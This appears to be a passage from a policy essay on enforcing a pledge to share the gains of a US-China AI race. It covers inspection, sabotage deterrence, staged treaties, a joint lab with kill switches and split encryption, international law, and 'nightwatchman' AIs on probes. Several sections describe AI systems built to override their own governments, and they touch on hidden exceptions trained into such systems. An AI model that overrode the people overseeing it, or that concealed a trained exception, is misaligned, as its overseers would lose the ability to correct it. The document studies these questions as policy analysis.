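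But inspection works in that example because each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The winner of an AI race would have no such preference when deciding whether to hand over stars. Inspectors could show that the winner had broken its promise, but they would not give it a reason to keep the promise. Katzke and Futerman distinguish verification from commitment on these grounds, and doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives enough when survival is at stake.

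Inspection can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because checks thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. AI might help. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes tools that could show a rival whether someone is building a particular weapon without revealing anything else. It adds that only a handful of projects are working on AI tools for better decisions and coordination, and that the field is immature.

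Countries also need a means of retaliating. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" for a situation in which each power can sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Forethought suggests that both sides might deliberately stay vulnerable to such sabotage, as the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to missiles under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A country would then need a much larger lead before it could gain by breaking the deal.

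Sabotage could start a war or become routine. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that experts disagree about whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without a full-scale conflict. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the race between the two countries as a one-round game. Cooperation produces the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Neither country can punish a breach later in such a game, so the result is a warning about what might happen if either came to think that the next round would be the last.

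### Short agreements renewed in stages

Short agreements guard against unwise terms and can help with enforcement. If each one covers only a small part of the resources, a party that cheats gains little and loses its place in the next agreement. The parties would need a first batch of resources they could both monitor, a date for new talks, and a rule for what happens if the talks fail.

Even a small first stage could calm a race. Suppose the rivals in Forethought's 10,000-unit model agree to split only the first 100 units, and whoever is stronger when the deal comes up for renewal takes the other 9,900. With logarithmic utility, the gap between winning and losing falls from 4 points to about 2.3, which would cut racing effort by 43%. With linear utility, racing effort would fall by only 1%. Both results assume that the stronger side lets the weaker one keep the 50 units it already has.

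All the remaining rivalry would then focus on the renewal date, which is why Forethought fears a race before it. The problem could also spread from later agreements to earlier ones. If both sides expect the fifth agreement to be the last, because one of them will be too strong afterwards to need a sixth, nothing protects the fifth, and they have less reason to honour the fourth.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has no expiry date. After 30 years in force, any of its main parties could call a conference to review it, but the treaty would continue unless they agreed to change it. A party that proposed an amendment and failed to get it could leave, though the whole process would take at least four years. No party called a conference when the 30 years ended in 1991. Instead, the parties signed a protocol that year banning mining.

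A sharing pledge could copy this rule, so that if negotiations failed, the old division would stay in place and neither side would have a deadline to race towards. However, the treaty has had an easier task, because nobody could make money from minerals under the Antarctic ice, and controlling them would not have helped any country dominate the others.

### AI systems that carry out the terms

A government could also put the pledge beyond its own control. Forethought suggests giving some decisions to AI systems that would carry out the agreement even if their owner later wanted to break it. One such system might run a launch site and send off the loser's probes on schedule. Another could damage its own country's economy if the government withheld the promised share. AI could also retaliate against a rival's breach in proportion to the offence. The Soviet Union had a crude version in Dead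 Hand, a system for launching its nuclear missiles after an attack had killed its leaders.

To deter a breach, the penalty has to be larger than the share. Suppose a winner owes 10% of its 10,000 units, and a device will destroy half of what it has if it refuses to pay. Paying leaves it with 9,000 units, while cheating leaves it with 10,000 if it can disable the device and 5,000 if it can't. A winner with logarithmic utility would cheat only if it was at least 85% sure of disabling the device, and one with linear utility only if it was at least 80% sure. The device can therefore deter cheating without being foolproof, but a winner with superintelligence might well be confident enough to cheat.

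Convincing the rival that the device works would be harder still. Inspectors would have to establish that the system they examined was the one actually in charge, that nobody had trained a hidden exception into it, and that no second AI built elsewhere could overrule it. Forethought acknowledges that this is the same monitoring problem, now applied to the device. Without such proof, the device would have no effect on the race. Dead Hand had the same weakness, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and it could not deter rivals who did not know about it.

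An AI that can overrule its government is also dangerous if it makes a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automatic system that no one could override might have retaliated. Designers could limit the damage from such mistakes by making the AI's responses small and slow, but the winner of an AI race might then decide to break its pledge and accept the consequences.

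A gentler option is to write the pledge into the published document that sets out how a leading AI should behave. In a forum discussion, *On owning galaxies*, one commenter argues that advanced AI may keep following such a document as its developer intended, as AI does today, and that the document won't simply require obedience to the chief executive. If so, the pledge would bind the winner until someone could rewrite the document or train a new AI without it.

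### An enforcer that both sides build

Two states have no government above them to enforce a pledge, but they could create an enforcer for this one purpose. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly building an impartial military force, run by AI systems that are bound to enforce the deal. It says nobody has been able to build such a world police force because an enforcer that strong would be the most valuable thing anyone could seize. It hopes AI could avoid this problem, since both sides would design the enforcer's motives together and might make them tamper-proof.

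Such a force wouldn't need to be stronger than both countries combined. Suppose each country has 40% of all resources, the enforcer has 20%, and military strength is proportional to resources. If one country attacked the other, the enforcer could join the victim and outmatch the attacker by 60 to 40. But if the attacker had secretly doubled its holdings first, it would outmatch the victim and the enforcer by 80 to 60. The enforcer therefore has to grow along with the two countries and watch them closely.

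An AI system that enforced the pledge would also have to exist before either side was far ahead. Both governments would then be giving an untested system the power to decide a war before either fully understood how such systems behave. If its design were flawed, both could lose their independence, whereas a broken pledge would harm only the loser of the race.

The two sides could instead become too dependent on each other to separate. Forethought gives the example of the European Union, whose members gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in most cases, currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. The process began in the early 1950s with coal and steel, the materials their armies needed. The modern equivalents might be chip factories and power stations. But France and West Germany began integrating after a war that had left neither able to dominate the other,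 and while American troops were stationed in Europe. The United States and China would start as rivals, and each has spent years trying to depend less on the other.

### Building the AI together

If both sides already control the leading AI, neither has to trust the other to share it later. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China merge two of their most successful AI companies into a joint laboratory, which they nickname OpenSeek. They think a simple promise to share AI models would fail, because a country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. They would therefore give the joint laboratory the most computing power and the highest salaries, so that anyone with access to its models would have the best in the world.

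The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The model is easy to share because copying software costs almost nothing, but the computers that run it are harder to share. Goldstein and Salib point out that the world's best AI is little use to a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival, since it can run 10,000 times fewer copies. They therefore want the two countries to split this computing power roughly equally, which they call perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan.

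An equal split of computing power is a stronger guarantee than a promise to share space resources, because each side would hold its half from the beginning. The plan would fail if either country could run a secret project that overtook the joint one. The joint laboratory might make a secret project easier, because each country would have the shared model to start from and engineers who knew how it worked. The plan would probably still need the inspections described earlier.

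Forethought's draft treaty for an international AI project, based on the satellite organisation Intelsat, has more detailed protections. The United States would own 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members would share 15%. China would not be a founder, because the United States would presumably refuse, but it could join later. Half the computing power would be in the United States. To stop the United States from seizing the project, Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. It would also encrypt the model and give each founder part of it, so that nobody could unlock it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

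The draft also contains something very close to a sharing pledge. Countries that stay outside the project but stop training the most advanced AI would receive "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", part of the profits, and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The draft doesn't define a fair share. Major decisions, including enforcement of the agreement, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

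The voting rule may be weaker than it looks. Votes are proportional to equity, but companies that buy equity get no votes. If companies bought all 23% on sale and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The only check on it would be that it would have to win over five of the other eight founders, most of which rely on it for defence.

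The technical protections could fail too. Ordinary computers have to decrypt a model to run it, so engineers at an American data centre might copy it while it was running. Forethought includes the encryption only "if technically feasible". Soldiers who seized a data centre could also try to disconnect the kill switches. Even so, these measures would make a takeover slower and more visible, and give the other members some time to respond.

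Rivals that didn't want to merge their projects could still own part of each other's. If China held 10% of the leading American AI company and the United States held 10% of the leading Chinese one, each would profit from the other's success. Unlike a pledge, this would give each side its claim before the race ended. But a government can confiscate or freeze what foreigners own on its territory. In 2022, Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. The winner of an AI race could do the same to a rival's shares with less justification.

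### Declarations, treaties and courts

A state can bind itself under international law without signing a treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In 1974, French leaders announced publicly that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. That December, the court ruled that these statements were legally binding and that it therefore had nothing left to decide. It held that a public declaration creates a legal duty if the state intends to be bound, even if nobody offers anything in return or formally accepts it.

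A president who clearly and publicly promised the world a tenth of the stars could therefore legally bind the country. A speech about AI benefiting humanity probably would not, because the court also said it would interpret declarations narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. Precise wording matters too. France moved its tests underground, and when New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the court refused because the original case was about atmospheric tests. Two rivals would do better to sign a treaty. In 1986, judges of the same court declined to treat a remark by Mali's president to a journalist as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary agreement.

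France kept its promise, but this was easy because it could still test underground. The court cannot force a great power to obey. It relies on the United Nations Security Council for enforcement, and the United States and China can each veto any action there. When Nicaragua won a case in 1986 against the United States for supporting rebels there, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. A legal duty gives officials, judges and other governments a reason to object to a breach, but it would achieve little more than an ordinary promise against a winner that could ignore all of them.

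Courts have much more power over companies. A judge can order a company to pay what it owes, seize its assets if it refuses and punish executives who defy the order. But someone must have the right to sue. As a rule, only an attorney general and a few others can sue over how an American charity uses its assets, so members of the public could not simply have demanded the profits above OpenAI's cap. A company's pledge should therefore name a beneficiary, such as a trust, that can enforce it. Courts in Britain and the United States are also reluctant to enforce a promise made in return for nothing, so companies could make their promises in exchange for one another's.

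Forethought also notes that most common-law courts won't let people sign over income from a contract that does not yet exist. A company could avoid this problem by promising to pay a share of whatever it earns, as publishers do when they promise royalties on future book sales. It could also transfer shares to a trustee now, which would leave it less to promise, though the trust would need protection against the company issuing new shares to everyone else, which would dilute its stake.

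All of this assumes the company is still weaker than the state whose courts are judging it. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a court order. A government that wanted the resources for itself could change the law or take over the company, and the beneficiaries would then have to rely on the government's promises.

### Enforcement between the stars

Even if the winner honours the pledge and both sides send out probes, each side has to trust colonies that it cannot see or reach for a very long time. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so news of a theft there would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and a response would take at least as long again. A party that discounted the future by only one part in a million each year would give a punishment five million years away less than 1% of its full weight. The threat of retaliation, which might work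 between neighbours on Earth, would therefore do little to deter theft at this distance.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry an enforcer, a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. It would always stay stronger than anyone in the new colony, and would stop the colony from seizing stars that belonged to others or sending out any probe without a nightwatchman of its own. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Forethought took the idea from a passing remark in a supplement to *AI 2040*.

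To enforce a sharing pledge, the nightwatchman would need a list or map of which stars belong to whom. That is much simpler than some of its other duties, such as preventing colonies from creating vast amounts of suffering. According to a comment on *AI 2040*, its supplement says that even defining torture and slavery is hard. Checking whether a probe had landed on someone else's star would not require such definitions.

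A pledge would also survive the failure of some nightwatchmen. Forethought wants them to be completely reliable, because a single rogue colony might find a way to destroy the universe. But if one in a thousand failed only to protect property, and the thieves spread no further, they would take about 0.1% of the loser's stars. The greater danger is a fault that all the nightwatchmen share. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but each extra design increases the chance that at least one has a serious flaw.

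Forethought also discusses the objection that the first rules might last indefinitely. It wants people to think carefully about them before any probe leaves, and perhaps delay settlement until they have. Another objection is that the nightwatchmen might need to watch every large factory in a star system, which some people would find intolerable. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

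For the two sides of an AI race, the main problem comes before launch. Whoever controls the Solar System can design the nightwatchmen in its own favour or send probes without them. To prevent this, the loser would have to inspect the first generation and be able to stop a launch that broke the rules. Nightwatchmen could then enforce a fair agreement at other stars, but they couldn't force a winner to accept one. They may also add little protection where colonies are easier to defend than to attack, because each side could protect what it had already settled. They would then mainly guard stars that their owners had yet to reach.

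### When neither side is ahead

Most of these devices need a rival strong enough to insist on them, and several need it to stay that strong. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that progress in governing AI probably requires parity, since the superpowers agreed to nuclear controls when each could destroy the other. But if power stays balanced, nobody wins outright and each side keeps a large share even without a pledge, so a pledge would work only when it wasn't needed.

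Suppose there is an 80% chance that the two countries in the 10,000-unit model stay balanced and get half each, with or without a pledge. In the other 20% of cases, one takes everything. Hurrying helps only in those cases, so the average gap between winning and losing is 0.8 points instead of 4. If the winner would honour a pledge only when its rival could force it to, signing one would not change this gap.

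The objection is much weaker if an agreement makes the balance last longer. Without an agreement, a country that was slightly ahead could take most of the sunlight in the Solar System and use it to become unbeatable. If both countries agreed to divide each new batch of nearby resources as it became available, they could enforce the agreement with the strength they already had, and neither would fall far behind. Suppose the balance had a 10% chance of breaking down each year without an agreement and a 2% chance with one. Its chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 12% to 67%, and the average gap between winning and losing over that period would fall from 3.5 points to 1.3.

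Those annual chances are invented, but they show which resources a pledge has to cover. Promising to share distant galaxies would not help keep the balance, because they add nothing to anyone's strength for an extremely long time. It might even distract negotiators while one side built most of the solar collectors.

A pledge also adds something if some of the devices keep working after the balance is gone. A rival has to be strong to get a kill switch or an enforcing AI installed, but it might not need to stay strong afterwards. In the example with an 80% chance of balance, suppose each country had promised the loser 10% and there was a one-in-three chance that the devices would make a dominant winner keep its promise. The average gap would fall modestly, from 0.8 points to about 0.6, but the reduction would come from cases where the loser would otherwise get nothing.

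Between parity and total dominance, a weaker country might be unable to win a war but still able to do a lot of damage. The stronger country would probably leave it some resources to avoid a fight, but both would have to guess how much would be enough. A written share would give them a figure to settle on. It would also make a breach obvious to allies and to the stronger country's citizens, who might not otherwise notice if its government took slightly more each year.

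The best time to get such terms may be when competition is close. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed as well as a leading American one, Goldstein and Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response to China's progress in AI was to collaborate. A country that expects to stay level with its rival gives up less by accepting limits than one that expects to pull far ahead. Frightened governments may need promises about security more urgently than promises about resources. Forethought recommends protecting national sovereignty after AGI so that other countries feel less need to race to build it themselves.

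### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China have begun to talk about advanced AI, but apparently not about sharing its rewards. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that China's uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence". Neither statement mentions dividing the benefits or verifying what the other side is building.

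The plans had become a little more specific by 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue forward at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week. In the reported remarks, Bessent didn't mention sharing benefits or inspecting each other's systems, and he said the two countries would go on competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

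Inspectors checking a pledge would need tests that both countries accepted, and exchanging testing methods could be a first step. The incident channel could let one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for a breach. But a commitment to keep humans in command would be hard to reconcile with AI systems that enforce a treaty against their own government's wishes.

The closest precedent suggests that verification could take years. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty nine years later, after two and a half years of formal talks.
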